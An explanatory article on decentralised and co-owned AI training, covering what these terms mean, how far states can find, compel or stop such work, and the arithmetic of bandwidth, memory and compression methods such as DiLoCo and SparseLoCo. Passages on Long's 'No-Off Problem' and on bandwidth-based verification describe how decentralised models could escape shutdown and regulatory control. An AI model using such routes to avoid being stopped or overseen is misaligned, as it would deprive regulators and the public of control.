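# Decentralised and co-owned AI models: technical limits and state control

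## What is a decentralised or co-owned AI model?

A decentralised AI model is one that many independent parties train or run over the internet on their own machines. Normally, one company does this work in its own data centres. With a co-owned model, several parties share the legal title, decision-making rights, income or physical possession that normally belong to a single developer. People who build one kind often hope to build the other too, but a model can be decentralised without being co-owned, or the reverse. Strangers can pool their machines to train a model in which none of them holds a stake, and a consortium could jointly own a model that is trained and run in a single data centre.

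### What a model consists of

A language model such as those behind ChatGPT is a neural network, made of layers of simple, connected calculating units. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and a large model has billions of weights, stored together as a file. Anyone with a full copy of that file, and machines with enough memory to load it, can run the model without asking its developer. Much of the argument over state control depends on this fact.

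The weights begin as more or less random numbers. In pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage of training, chips process a very large body of text in batches, compare the network's predictions with the actual text, and adjust the weights slightly after each batch. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026), this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of US dollars. Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing model, for instance to radiological images, and it costs far less. Inference is the use of the trained model. When somebody types a question, the chips compute an answer from the weights without changing them.

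Developers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. A common rule of thumb is six FLOP per weight for each token (word fragment) of training text, two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. Training a model with 10 billion weights on one trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²² FLOP. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, gives the same figure for a run of that size in its survey *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). Under Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, a model is presumed to carry "systemic risk" once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

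When many people train a model together, each participant's machine or group of machines is called a node. A node may be a home gaming computer or a rack of data-centre chips. Data moves over fast links within a node but has to cross the internet to reach another one.

### Three meanings of "decentralised"

The word "decentralised" conflates three things that can vary separately: where the computers are, who coordinates them, and who owns the resulting model.

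*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025), a paper on what these methods mean for AI governance, places three models on a chart with two axes, the number of parties and the number of locations involved in training. Elon Musk's company xAI trained Grok 3 in a single place, so that model is centralised by both measures. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres, but it ran the whole job and kept the resulting model. The startup Prime Intellect organised the training of INTELLECT-1 on machines that many contributors supplied from different continents. The paper treats the fourth combination, in which many parties would bring their computing power to one location, as hypothetical and marks it only with a question mark.

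Their chart has no axis for ownership, and a fourth example shows why it needs one. The Chinese company Alibaba trains its Qwen models itself, then publishes the weights of many of them for anyone to download, making those models open-weight. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes how smaller versions of the Qwen3.5 family of February 2026 circulated publicly, with official instructions and in compressed form, so that people could run them on their own computers. The training did not have to be decentralised for copies of the models to end up on a great many private machines.

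| Model | Machines during training | Who coordinated the training | Who had the weights after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | One site | xAI | xAI |
| GPT-4.5 | Several sites | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| INTELLECT-1 | Many contributors' sites | Prime Intellect | Anyone who downloaded them |
| Qwen3.5 (open versions) | The developer's own choice of sites | Alibaba | Anyone who downloaded them |

None of the four is co-owned in a strong sense. Someone who downloads Qwen3.5 has a working copy and may do a great deal with it, but has no vote on the next version and no share of Alibaba's income.

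Some projects want to reverse this, so that people hold shares in a model that nobody has a copy of. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) sets out the best-known plan of this kind. Long works at Pluralis Research, a company that builds such systems. Contributors would receive partial ownership in proportion to the computing they supply, and the network would split the weights among its nodes so that no participant could ever assemble the full set. In 2024 this was a proposal, and Long left the technical details for later work.

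A model's training and its use can each be decentralised without the other, so the same three questions arise again once training is over. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI at the point of use, lists networks such as Petals that split a single request across machines in different places, whose owners have no particular reason to trust one another. A model trained on a single company's cluster can run on such a network if its weights are open.

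### Distributed and decentralised training

Writers on AI policy often use "decentralised" and "co-owned" interchangeably, which causes confusion. *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, uses "decentralized training" mostly for companies that spread one run over several data centres, as Google did with its first Gemini model. Epoch AI has also applied the word to the giant linked sites of Microsoft and Google, while acknowledging that most people picture thousands of small data centres or private individuals pooling their spare machines. A government reading about decentralised training therefore cannot tell from the word alone whether it should worry about a company like Microsoft or about hobbyists.

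Kryś and colleagues propose separate meanings for "distributed" and "decentralised" training. In *distributed* training, a central entity coordinates a run across physically distant pools of computing power. In *decentralised* training, a community provides the computing power and no central entity coordinates the run. Engineers used to call any run on more than one chip "distributed", but every large model now needs many chips, so the old meaning no longer distinguishes one large model from another. Both kinds of training rely on the same technical advances, chiefly methods that let machines exchange far less data, but the motives differ. Large companies distribute training because it is hard to get enough electricity at one location. The biggest runs of 2025 drew well over 100 megawatts, roughly the demand of 80,000 households, and the projections that Kryś and colleagues cite reach 5 gigawatts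 or more by 2030. In the slides for their paper, Kryś and colleagues call the motives for decentralised training mainly "ideological": open source, a dislike of concentrated power, and an affinity with blockchains.

Kryś and colleagues describe two ways in which a network can have a centre. It may have an algorithmic centre, a single server through which all updates to the model pass, or an operational one, an organisation that tells each chip what to do and monitors its status. A true peer-to-peer network would have neither. Newcomers could join without anyone's approval, the nodes would check one another's work with the help of cryptographic proofs, and when a machine failed, the rest would reorganise and carry on. Kryś and colleagues reported that no training protocol was fully decentralised as of July 2025, and their slides mark the absence of a coordinator as "to be achieved". Prime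 Intellect had named full decentralisation as a goal.

Yet their chart classifies INTELLECT-1 as decentralised training, even though Prime Intellect organised it. This suggests that decentralisation is a matter of degree, and that the runs so far combine many outside contributors with an identifiable organiser. The organiser matters most to regulators because it gives them someone to contact.

### What it would mean to be beyond a state's reach

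Advocates and critics both talk of models that no government can control. That claim is too vague to assess as it stands, but it can be split into whether the state can find the people and machines involved, whether it can compel them, and whether it can stop the work. These questions roughly match the three things Kryś and colleagues fear decentralised training could erode: detectability, a point of accountability, and "shutdownability".

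Regulators of computing power have relied most on being able to find it. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026), which proposes a training method for consumer machines, repeats the standard reasons why computing power is governable: authorities can detect it, count it and deny it to people, and a few firms dominate its supply. Most of this still holds when training is distributed across data centres. The researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer that only around a dozen companies own data centres that could deliver the computing power for a frontier model (one among the most capable of its time), even when they combine several sites. Linking those sites also takes so much fibre-optic construction that it is difficult to hide. This argument depends on the size of each site, however, so it does not apply to training spread across ordinary computers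 in ten thousand homes.

Police may know exactly which flat in a foreign city houses a node and still have no legal power to act against it. Governments can overcome this by cooperating, but the power then belongs to several states acting together. A company such as OpenAI is much easier for its home state to put pressure on, because its offices, staff and bank accounts there are under that state's jurisdiction.

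A state that wants to stop the work might try to halt a training run, prevent people from using the finished model, or keep the weights from spreading further. In the case of Qwen, Chinese authorities can find Alibaba and compel it, and they could stop it from training the next model. But as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, nobody can recall open weights after release. Kryś and colleagues note that running a large open-weight model for many users at once still takes specialised chips, which mostly sit in data centres and cost more than most people can pay. A state therefore keeps some control over large-scale use even after it can no longer control who has the weights. Networks that spread inference over many small machines would weaken that control.

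A model can pass one test and fail another, and the results will differ between a state that hosts most of the machines and one that hosts none.

### Why people want such models, and why others object

The most commonly cited motive for decentralising AI is fear of concentrated power. Long argues that the cost of training is pushing the field towards an oligopoly, in which a handful of corporations and states own the models that everyone else depends on. In his example, most schoolchildren learn from AI tutors built on a few base models whose training data is a trade secret, so a few companies shape how those children see the world, including how they see oligopolies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that some models could enable acute misuse if developers release the weights, while others could concentrate a great deal of power if developers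 keep them closed.

A second motive is fear of depending on foreign models and of being cut off from them. Long expects smaller developed countries to end up as consumers of foreign models, with little influence over how those models behave. The government of the country that made the models would set their rules, and users elsewhere never chose that government. Falling prices don't solve this, because a country can have cheap access to AI without being able to make its own. *The Open-Weight Paradox* observes that prices have fallen most steeply for running existing models, while the infrastructure for advanced training keeps becoming more concentrated.

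Jake Brukhman, an investor in decentralised technology, argues in Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026) that a decentralised network can save money by using devices people have already paid for, wherever power is cheap, which avoids the expense of buildings and cooling. He also claims that every major objection to the approach no longer holds, but this overstates his evidence. He cites one run with 8 billion weights and another with 72 billion (Covenant-72B), and the number of weights doesn't show how good the models are or how much computing was used to train them. Seven months earlier, Epoch AI had estimated that the largest completed decentralised pre-training runs used about a thousandth of the computing used for the biggest models of the day.

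Kryś and colleagues mention a less discussed benefit, which is access to private data. Car makers, hospitals and individuals hold far more data than is on the public internet, and many will not hand it to an AI company. If a model is trained where the data is stored, the owners can contribute without giving their records away or sending them across a border.

The objections mostly concern who is responsible for a model and who can shut it down. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that peer-to-peer training leaves a regulator with no single point of control to target. If the resulting model does harm, it is unclear whether the software's author, the thousands who lent machines, or the people who used the model should answer for it.

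Long gives the fullest account of the off-switch problem, which he calls the "No-Off Problem" and rates as the most significant long-term risk of his own proposal. A few people can stop a model in a company's data centre by cutting the power, but a model on a decentralised network keeps running as long as enough nodes remain online to hold it. To stop it, nearly everyone must leave within a short time. A capable model earns its owners money, which gives them a reason to stay and attracts new participants to replace those who leave.

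Long nevertheless concludes that decentralisation lowers the overall risk. He argues that the training data and methods would be public, and that nobody could remove the safeguards alone, because nobody would hold a full copy and changes would need collective consent. His conclusion deserves some caution because he has a company to build on the idea and his argument assumes a network whose weights nobody can extract. By his own account, no system at the time combined even the basic technical properties that large-scale decentralised training requires.

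The critics' worst case, an ungovernable AI that nobody can shut down, is not well established either. Kryś and colleagues call it speculative in their slides, and in their paper they decline to say whether decentralisation is good or bad on balance. They would judge it by marginal risk, meaning the harm that decentralised models make possible beyond what people can already do with other models. If decentralised models stay well behind the frontier and defences against misuse improve in the meantime, governments may not need to intervene.

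## Why does training need such fast connections?

Ordinary training keeps every copy of a model identical, so the machines holding them have to swap a huge list of numbers after each small correction to the weights. A large model goes through hundreds of thousands of corrections. Chips in a data centre usually make each swap in seconds or less over dedicated cables, but one swap takes days over home broadband.

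### One training step

Each step of training uses one batch of text to improve the weights a little. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the network traffic that training generates, divides a step into four phases. In the forward pass, the text goes through the model's layers in order, and the model predicts the next token at each position. The backward pass works from the last layer to the first and calculates how the error would change if each weight were slightly different. The results, one number per weight, make up the gradient, which gives the direction to adjust each weight. A model with 10 billion weights therefore has a gradient of 10 billion numbers. A chip can rarely process a whole batch at once, so it works through smaller portions and adds up their gradients. After that, an algorithm called the optimiser updates the weights.

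Batches usually contain between one million and ten million tokens. One batch for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, was as long as 26 copies of Dante's *Divine Comedy*. Avesani and colleagues tested a far smaller model, with about 128 million weights, on a single data-centre GPU (graphics processing unit, the kind of chip that does most AI training). The GPU processed about 105,000 tokens a second, so a batch of 524,288 tokens takes about five seconds.

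Eight such GPUs can share the batch and finish their parts in about 0.6 seconds. Each processes different text, so each computes a different gradient. If each GPU updated its copy of the model using only its own gradient, the copies would drift apart. The GPUs therefore add their gradients together and share the total, an operation called an all-reduce, before they all apply the same update. In the common ring version, pieces of the gradient travel around a circle of machines twice, once to collect the sums and once to distribute them. With N machines, each one sends 2 × (N − 1)/N times the size of the gradient, which is nearly double when N is large. Here the gradient takes up 256 megabytes, so each GPU sends about 450 megabytes.

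A home connection that uploads 60 megabits per second (Mbps) needs a minute to send that much, since a byte is eight bits. Eight of these GPUs, each in a different home, would therefore take about a minute to finish a step that one of them could finish alone in five seconds.

### Three ways to divide the work

The method just described is *data parallelism*. Every participant has a full working copy of the model, called a replica, and processes its own share of the text.

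*Pipeline parallelism* divides the model by layers. The first machine runs the first few layers and passes its intermediate results, known as activations, to the second machine, which runs the next few, and so on. In the backward pass, gradients for those activations return along the same route. Each machine communicates only with its neighbours, but it can't start on a piece of text until the previous machine's results arrive. Engineers split the batch into small portions so that later machines can work on one portion while the first machine starts the next.

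*Tensor parallelism* splits the calculations inside every layer across machines, which then have to combine their partial results twice per layer on the way forward and twice on the way back. In Avesani and colleagues' example, the machines have to do this once every 1.5 to 3 milliseconds.

The table compares the three methods on the 12-layer, 128-million-weight model, using eight machines with 60 Mbps uploads and a batch split into 16 portions. The times cover only sending and assume that the connection is never idle.

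| Method | Each machine holds | Each machine sends | How often per step | Sending time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | The whole model | Its part in summing the gradient, about 450 MB | Once | 1 minute |
| Pipeline parallelism | One or two layers | Activations forward and their gradients back, 50 MB each | 16 times in each direction | 3.5 minutes |
| Tensor parallelism | A slice of every layer | Its part in combining results, about 90 MB | 768 times | 2.5 hours |

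Nobody in this literature recommends tensor parallelism over long distances. *CrossPipe* (2025), a paper on training across data centres, rules it out between distant sites, and Avesani and colleagues advise using it only among chips in the same machine or in a group with equally fast connections.

There is less agreement about the other two. Most decentralised projects have used data parallelism, but *GeoPipe* (2025) and *GeoTrain* (2026), both on training across widely separated sites, favour pipelines. The table seems to contradict these papers because its model is so small. In data parallelism, computation and communication both grow with the number of weights, so a larger model doesn't improve the ratio between them. In a pipeline, computation grows with the square of the layers' width (how many numbers represent each token), while the activations grow only in proportion to the width.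 The developers of SWARM, an early system for running pipelines over the internet, call this the square-cube law, and Epoch AI cites it as a reason pipelines become practical on slow links as models grow.

Some practical evidence supports this. *Decentralized Training Looms* (Long, 2024) reports that pipeline methods trained a model with 1.3 billion weights over 200 Mbps connections at roughly half the normal speed. However, the model is small by current standards, and Long's company builds pipeline systems.

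### The arithmetic of bandwidth

Bandwidth is the amount of data a connection carries per second. For data parallelism, Epoch AI estimates the time for one exchange as follows (parameters here are the weights):

**exchange time = 2 × number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ bandwidth**

The factor of 2 covers sending and receiving. It also applies to a home connection, which normally downloads much faster than it uploads, because in a ring all-reduce each machine has to upload almost twice the size of the gradient.

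Epoch's worked example is a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, with 32 bits for each number in the gradient and an upload speed of 60 Mbps:

- One exchange moves 2 × 671 billion × 32 bits, or about 43 trillion bits. At 60 million bits per second, that takes roughly 716,000 seconds, a little over 8 days.
- DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million, which makes about 235,000 updates.
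- At 8 days each, 235,000 updates take some 5,000 years.

The formula can also give the largest model whose exchanges fit within a time limit. If the limit is ten minutes, the connection can move 36 billion bits per exchange. Dividing by 2 and then by 32 gives a model of about 560 million weights, which Epoch rounds to 600 million. That is less than a thousandth of the size of DeepSeek-V3.

The 5,000-year estimate assumes a deliberately naive method, and simple changes would reduce it. Using 16-bit gradients, for instance, would halve it. The assumed home connection speed is, if anything, generous. Speedtest measured a median US upload speed of 56 Mbps in February 2026, according to Ezee Fiber, an American internet provider. SpeedOf.Me, another testing site, puts the median at 38.5 Mbps, at which Epoch's run would take more than 8,000 years. No plausible broadband upgrade would close a gap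 this large, so decentralised projects instead exchange updates less often and compress them, as in the DiLoCo family of methods.

NVIDIA now sells a system, Vera Rubin, that puts 72 GPUs in one rack. Each GPU has 3 terabytes per second of bandwidth to the others in the rack and, counting both directions, 0.45 terabytes per second for traffic beyond it. In one direction, that outside link carries 1.8 terabits per second, or 30,000 times the 60 Mbps home upload. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* gives 1.6 terabits. At 1.8 terabits per second, one link could carry the 43 trillion bits of Epoch's exchange in about 24 seconds, and a real cluster would spread the load over many links. Long's 2024 comparison put data-centre links at about 500 gigabits per second and internet links at 200 megabits, a ratio of 2,500.

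Some proposals for governing AI rely on this gap. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest that inspectors could restrict the data flowing in and out of a group of, say, 128 chips. The chips could still answer users' questions, which takes little bandwidth, but could not exchange gradients fast enough to join a large training run efficiently. Scher and Thiergart also list progress in distributed training among the main difficulties for verification, and training methods that need less bandwidth would weaken this restriction.

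### Latency

Latency is the time even a tiny message takes to arrive. More bandwidth doesn't shorten it, because the signal still has to travel the same distance. Light in glass fibre covers about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a message from London to Tokyo needs almost 50 milliseconds, even over a direct cable with no other delays.

SpeedOf.Me measured a median latency of 30 milliseconds in the United States, while Ezee Fiber cites a Speedtest figure of 13 milliseconds. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* assumes 9 microseconds for a data centre, less than a thousandth of either figure.

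The effect depends on how often the machines have to wait for one another. With tensor parallelism, the total delay per pass through the model is at least 4 × the number of layers × the latency. A model with 80 layers makes 320 exchanges. At 9 microseconds each they add about 3 milliseconds, whereas at 30 milliseconds they add almost 10 seconds, even on a connection with unlimited bandwidth. (Epoch calculates that latency would eventually limit training inside data centres too, though only for runs far larger than today's.)

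Data parallelism works much better because it needs only one exchange per update. But that exchange takes many rounds of messages, and in a ring the number of rounds grows with the number of machines. Ten thousand homes would need about 20,000 rounds, so at 30 milliseconds per round they would spend ten minutes just waiting. A branching tree would need fewer than 30 rounds and less than a second of waiting. However, Avesani and colleagues point out that traffic piles up at the machines near the root of the tree, and in a network of homes those machines would also have ordinary home connections.

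### Memory

A machine that trains a model has to store much more than the weights. *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on saving memory during training, popularised a count that engineers still use. In a common set-up with the Adam optimiser, each weight needs 16 bytes:

- 2 bytes for the working copy of the weight;
- 2 bytes for its gradient;
- 4 bytes for a more precise copy of the weight, which the optimiser updates;
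- 8 bytes for two running averages that Adam keeps, one of recent gradients and one of their squares.

The activations also take up memory. *ZeRO* gives the example of a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights. Its weights fill only 3 gigabytes, yet researchers could not train it on a 32-gigabyte GPU using the standard software of the time.

At 16 bytes per weight, a replica with 72 billion weights needs 1,152 gigabytes of memory. That would fill four of Nvidia's new Rubin GPUs, which have 288 gigabytes each, and leave no room for activations. The graphics card in a gaming PC has a few tens of gigabytes at most, so no gaming PC can hold the replica on its own.

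*FlashOptim* (Gonzalez Ortiz, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) stores these numbers more compactly, cutting the 16 bytes per weight to 7, or to 5 in some set-ups, without measurable harm to the models tested. The 72-billion-weight replica would still need at least 360 gigabytes.

With data parallelism, this limit determines who can take part. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of exactly this size that contributors trained over the internet. Anyone who followed the protocol could join without approval, but the organisers expected each participant to bring at least eight Nvidia B200 data-centre GPUs. Each participant split one replica across the eight GPUs, using their fast local links, and still had to move some of the records out of GPU memory during phases of training that did not need them. A state searching for such participants would look for servers of this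 class, which are much rarer than gaming PCs.

Pipeline parallelism lets smaller machines take part in training. Long notes that the weights of one layer of Llama 3 70B, a Meta model similar in size to Covenant-72B, take up only about 2 gigabytes. With everything else that training requires, one layer of Covenant-72B takes up roughly 14 gigabytes, which fits on a good gaming card. Covenant-72B has 80 layers, so 80 homes could hold one replica between them.

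But this brings the bandwidth problem back. Covenant-72B represents each token with 8,192 numbers, and its training texts are 2,048 tokens long. At two bytes per number, one text produces 34 megabytes of activations at every boundary between machines, plus the same amount of gradients on the way back. A home in the middle of the chain would need about 9 seconds to upload both. At that rate, the chain would take about 150 years to process the 1.1 trillion tokens used to train Covenant-72B. To finish in a year, about 150 chains, or 12,000 homes, would have to work in parallel, and the chains would also have to combine their gradients. Compression can shrink the activations, but without it, homes that pool their memory this way have to send far more data.

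### Unequal and unreliable machines

The chips in a data centre are nearly identical, and one operator manages them. A volunteer network mixes old and new chips on good and bad connections, and people switch their machines off. When every machine waits for the others at each update, a few slow ones delay them all. Losing a machine from a pipeline does more damage, because it may hold the only copy of some of the model's layers.

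Epoch AI regards these problems, and that of trust between strangers, as matters of engineering effort that won't prevent training at scale. It considers low bandwidth a more important problem, but expects methods that reduce communication to keep it from limiting training in the near term. It mainly doubts whether decentralised networks can gather enough computing power. Long describes how SWARM keeps a pipeline running when machines drop out. Several machines hold the same layers, and the system sends work to whichever of them is available. If one drops out, the others still have its weights, but the duplicates take up some of the network's memory.

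Covenant-72B provides more recent evidence for data parallelism. Its protocol accepted updates from at most 20 participants in each round, and Lidin and colleagues kept slightly more than 20 active so that a replacement was ready when someone left. On average, 24.4 participants were active and 16.9 contributed to each round, while at least 70 took part at some point in the run. The software scaled each update relative to the median size so that a single faulty, oversized update could not dominate the total. Validators scored the updates to catch dishonest participants.

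The dropouts still forced the organisers to change the training schedule. Developers normally reduce the size of the weight adjustments according to a schedule fixed in advance. Participation was lower than planned, so the organisers paused that schedule for 13,500 steps to give the smaller group time to process the intended amount of text. Training continued and the model reached its target, which supports Epoch's view. But the run had no more than 20 contributors per round, all of them expected to bring data-centre hardware. Ten thousand gaming PCs would vary far more in speed and drop out far more often.

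## How far can the communication be cut, and what does that cost?

With current methods, a replica can upload several thousand times less data than in the naive set-up behind Epoch AI's 5,000-year estimate. Replicas exchange updates only once every few dozen or few hundred steps, and send only a small fraction of each update. As a result, the model learns less from the same amount of computing, and this loss grows as more replicas join. Each participant still needs enough memory for a full replica, unless the developers split the model between machines.

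### The DiLoCo algorithm

Most of this work builds on DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication". Douillard, Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind (*DiLoCo*, 2023) adapted the method from federated averaging, which trains a shared model on data that stays on many separate devices.

In ordinary data parallelism, replicas combine their gradients after every step. In DiLoCo, each replica first takes H steps alone, where H is usually somewhere between 15 and 500. If θ stands for the shared weights and R for the number of replicas, one round goes like this:

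1. Every replica starts from θ and trains on its own text for H steps with an ordinary "inner" optimiser, usually a version of Adam. Replica i ends up with slightly different weights, θᵢ.
2. Each replica subtracts its new weights from the shared ones to get its pseudo-gradient: **Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ**.
3. The replicas exchange their pseudo-gradients and average them: **Δ = (sum of all Δᵢ) ÷ R**.
4. An "outer" optimiser updates the shared weights. It keeps a fading record of earlier averages, m, known as momentum: **m ← βm + Δ**, and then **θ ← θ − α(Δ + βm)**.

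Here α sets the size of the outer step and β sets how slowly the record fades. Every replica then starts the next round from the new θ.

Suppose two replicas start with a weight of 1.000 and finish at 0.990 and 0.994. Their pseudo-gradients are 0.010 and 0.006, with an average of 0.008. If α is 0.5, β is 0.9 and there is no momentum yet, the outer optimiser lowers the weight by 0.5 × (0.008 + 0.9 × 0.008), or 0.0076, close to the 0.008 that plain averaging would give. If the next round's average is again 0.008, the momentum rises to 0.0152 and the weight falls by 0.0108. The steps therefore grow when successive rounds move a weight in the same direction.

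The main test in 2023 used a model with 150 million weights that had already had 24,000 steps of ordinary training. Eight replicas trained it for another 64,000 steps and exchanged pseudo-gradients every 500 steps, so they communicated only 128 times. The model's perplexity (how uncertain it is about the next token, so lower is better) fell to 15.02. Ordinary data parallelism with the same total computing reached 15.30 and communicated 500 times as often. The best result, 14.72, came from running eight times as many steps sequentially, which took eight times as long.

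Douillard, Feng and colleagues also found that communicating every 1,000 steps instead of every 50, a 20-fold reduction, made perplexity 2.9% worse. Increasing the number of replicas from eight to 64 took eight times as much computing but lowered perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96.

These models were very small, with at most 400 million weights. Still, exchanging every 500 steps would in principle reduce Epoch's 5,000 years of communication to ten years. Prime Intellect later trained INTELLECT-1 with DiLoCo, using 100 steps between exchanges and 8 bits per number.

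### Training while the data travels

In the original DiLoCo, the network link is idle while the replicas train, then has to carry an update for the entire model at once while the chips wait. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) made three changes to this method.

Douillard, Donchev and colleagues divided the model into fragments of a few layers each and synchronised each fragment on its own schedule. With H = 100 and two fragments, the replicas exchange the first at steps 100 and 200 and the second at steps 150 and 250. The total amount of data stays the same, but the link carries only half as much at a time. Replicas also keep training while a fragment is in transit. When the updated version arrives a few steps later, each replica blends it with its own copy, which has changed in the meantime. The third change is quantisation, or storing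 each number with fewer bits. The replicas send 4 bits per number instead of 32, one for the sign and three for the rough size, but still average in 32 bits. The researchers found no sign that quantisation harmed the models.

In their simulations of models with 1 to 100 billion weights, chips could stay busy 95% of the time on links of 1 to 5 gigabits per second, while data parallelism needed 100 to 300. Even 1 gigabit per second is about 17 times the 60 Mbps home upload in Epoch's example, but the simulated replicas were data-centre clusters that finish a step quickly. A slower machine produces updates less often, so a slower link can keep up with it. The actual training experiments used only two replicas and models of up to 4 billion weights.

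In Streaming DiLoCo, one slow or broken replica still holds up all the others, which is a serious problem over the internet. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, April 2026) addresses this with replicas that never wait for one another. Each replica sends its fragments to a central synchroniser, which needs fragments from only a minimum number of replicas (one, in most of the tests) before it proceeds. The synchroniser then waits briefly for fragments from other replicas, averages what it has and sends the result back. Replicas that have processed more text since the last exchange count for more in the average.

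In a test with eight replicas on two types of chip, waiting for every replica kept the hardware busy 84% of the time. Without any waiting, this rose to 100%, but the model's average score on image tasks fell from 37.6 to 25.7. With the grace period, the hardware stayed fully busy and the score was 37.0.

Douillard, Rush and colleagues also simulated the failures that would occur in a cluster of 1.2 million chips. With their method, the cluster used 88% of its capacity for useful work, compared with 58% for data parallelism that shrinks when chips fail and grows again when they recover. The 5-billion-weight models trained in these two ways scored about the same. The method matched ordinary training when it used eight replicas and models of up to 9 billion weights. All of this hardware belonged to Google, so the synchroniser could accept what it received without verifying it.

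A state that finds and seizes a central synchroniser can also interrupt the run, however many homes or countries the replicas are in. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues, June 2026), from Long's company, Pluralis Research, describes a method that needs no central synchroniser. It uses "gossip", in which each machine averages its numbers with one randomly chosen partner. A single broken link can abort an exchange around a ring, but with gossip it only leaves the replicas a little less alike.

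Their method can also average the weights of all replicas in the background. At the end of a round, each replica sends off its weights and immediately starts the next round from its own copy. By the time it has a new pseudo-gradient, the average has arrived, and the replica applies the pseudo-gradient to that average. In tests with models of up to roughly a billion weights, chips spent much more of their time computing than with DiLoCo. The models learned at a comparable rate, and in some set-ups almost exactly as well.

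### Sending only the largest changes

Quantisation can shrink an update by at most a factor of 16 if each number needs at least 2 of its original 32 bits. To shrink the update further, developers leave out most of the numbers, which is called sparsification. *Top-k* sparsification keeps only the k numbers furthest from zero.

Simply adding this to DiLoCo works badly. Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, suspect that the outer momentum preserves the few large changes that get through, which then dominate later updates. Their own method, SparseLoCo, drops the outer momentum. Each replica instead keeps a private record, e, of everything it has not yet sent, a technique known as error feedback. After H steps alone, it takes its pseudo-gradient Δ and does the following:

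- It adds the new changes to the old leftovers, which fade a little each round: **e ← βe + Δ**, with β = 0.95.
- It selects the largest entries and quantises them (Q): **Δ̂ = Q(Top-k(e))**.
- It sends Δ̂ and keeps the rest, including the rounding errors: **e ← e − Δ̂**.
- It averages the Δ̂ from all replicas and updates the shared weights: **θ ← θ − α × (average of Δ̂)**.

Small changes are therefore delayed rather than lost. Say an entry has to reach 0.005 to be among the largest, and one weight changes by only 0.002 every round. Its entry in e grows from 0.002 to 0.0039 and then to 0.0057, so the replica sends it in the third round.

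The record also has much of the same effect as the momentum it replaces, since both carry past changes forward. Sarfi and colleagues tested this on a model with 512 million weights. Removing DiLoCo's outer momentum raised the loss (the average prediction error) from 2.76 to 2.87. Keeping a separate momentum on each replica and repeatedly deleting its largest entries, much as SparseLoCo does with e, left the loss at 2.76.

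To quantise the selected values, SparseLoCo sorts them into four bins and sends a 2-bit bin number for each, plus a small table of each bin's average. Two bits gave the same loss as 32 (2.70), but one bit raised it to 4.79. Sending a random 3% of entries instead of the largest 3% raised the loss from 2.70 to 2.98.

DeMo, an earlier method from the company Nous Research, also sends only the most significant changes and saves up the rest, but does so after every step. The table compares the methods on the 512-million-weight model, with eight replicas and 10 billion tokens of text.

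| Method | Number of exchanges | Size of each update | Updates per replica in total | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data parallelism | 2,445 | 1.02 GB | 2,500 GB | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo (H = 15) | 163 | 512 MB | 84 GB | 2.76 |
| DeMo | 2,445 | 10 MB | 24 GB | 2.83 |
| SparseLoCo (H = 15) | 163 | 17 MB | 2.8 GB | 2.70 |

SparseLoCo reaches almost the same loss as ordinary training while sending about a nine-hundredth of the data. But its developers made these measurements themselves, including those of rival methods, and the model is small.

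### The compression in Covenant-72B

Covenant-72B used SparseLoCo on a much larger model, with 30 steps between exchanges. Lidin and colleagues divided the weights into blocks of 4,096 and compressed each block separately:

- They kept 64 of the 4,096 numbers in a block.
- Each of these took 2 bits for its value and 12 bits for its position, because 12 bits can distinguish 4,096 positions.
- A block therefore took 64 × 14 = 896 bits, or about 0.22 bits per weight.
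- Compared with 32 bits per weight, this is 146 times less.
- For 72 billion weights, one upload came to about 2 gigabytes. Uncompressed, it would have been 288.

Most of the upload consists of positions. In theory, 7.36 bits per position would be enough and would cut the upload to 1.3 gigabytes, but Lidin and colleagues found that packing them so tightly took too much extra work.

In Epoch's example of the model with 671 billion weights on a 60 Mbps home upload, the same settings would cut the total upload time for the run from 5,000 years to about seven months, with each upload taking 41 minutes. The home would also need more than 10 terabytes of memory for its replica, at the usual 16 bytes per weight.

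Lidin and colleagues report that each round of Covenant-72B consisted of 20 minutes of training and, on average, 70 seconds for everything else, so the chips were training 94.5% of the time. They give the speed limits as 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads, but at those speeds the transfers would take far longer than 70 seconds. Each participant would need almost two and a half minutes to upload 2 gigabytes and another ten to download the updates of up to 19 others. The 70 seconds would make sense if the limits were in megabytes rather than megabits per second, which is eight times as fast and well beyond an ordinary home connection. At the speeds as printed, the chips would have been training a little over 60% of the time, which would still be workable but much less impressive.

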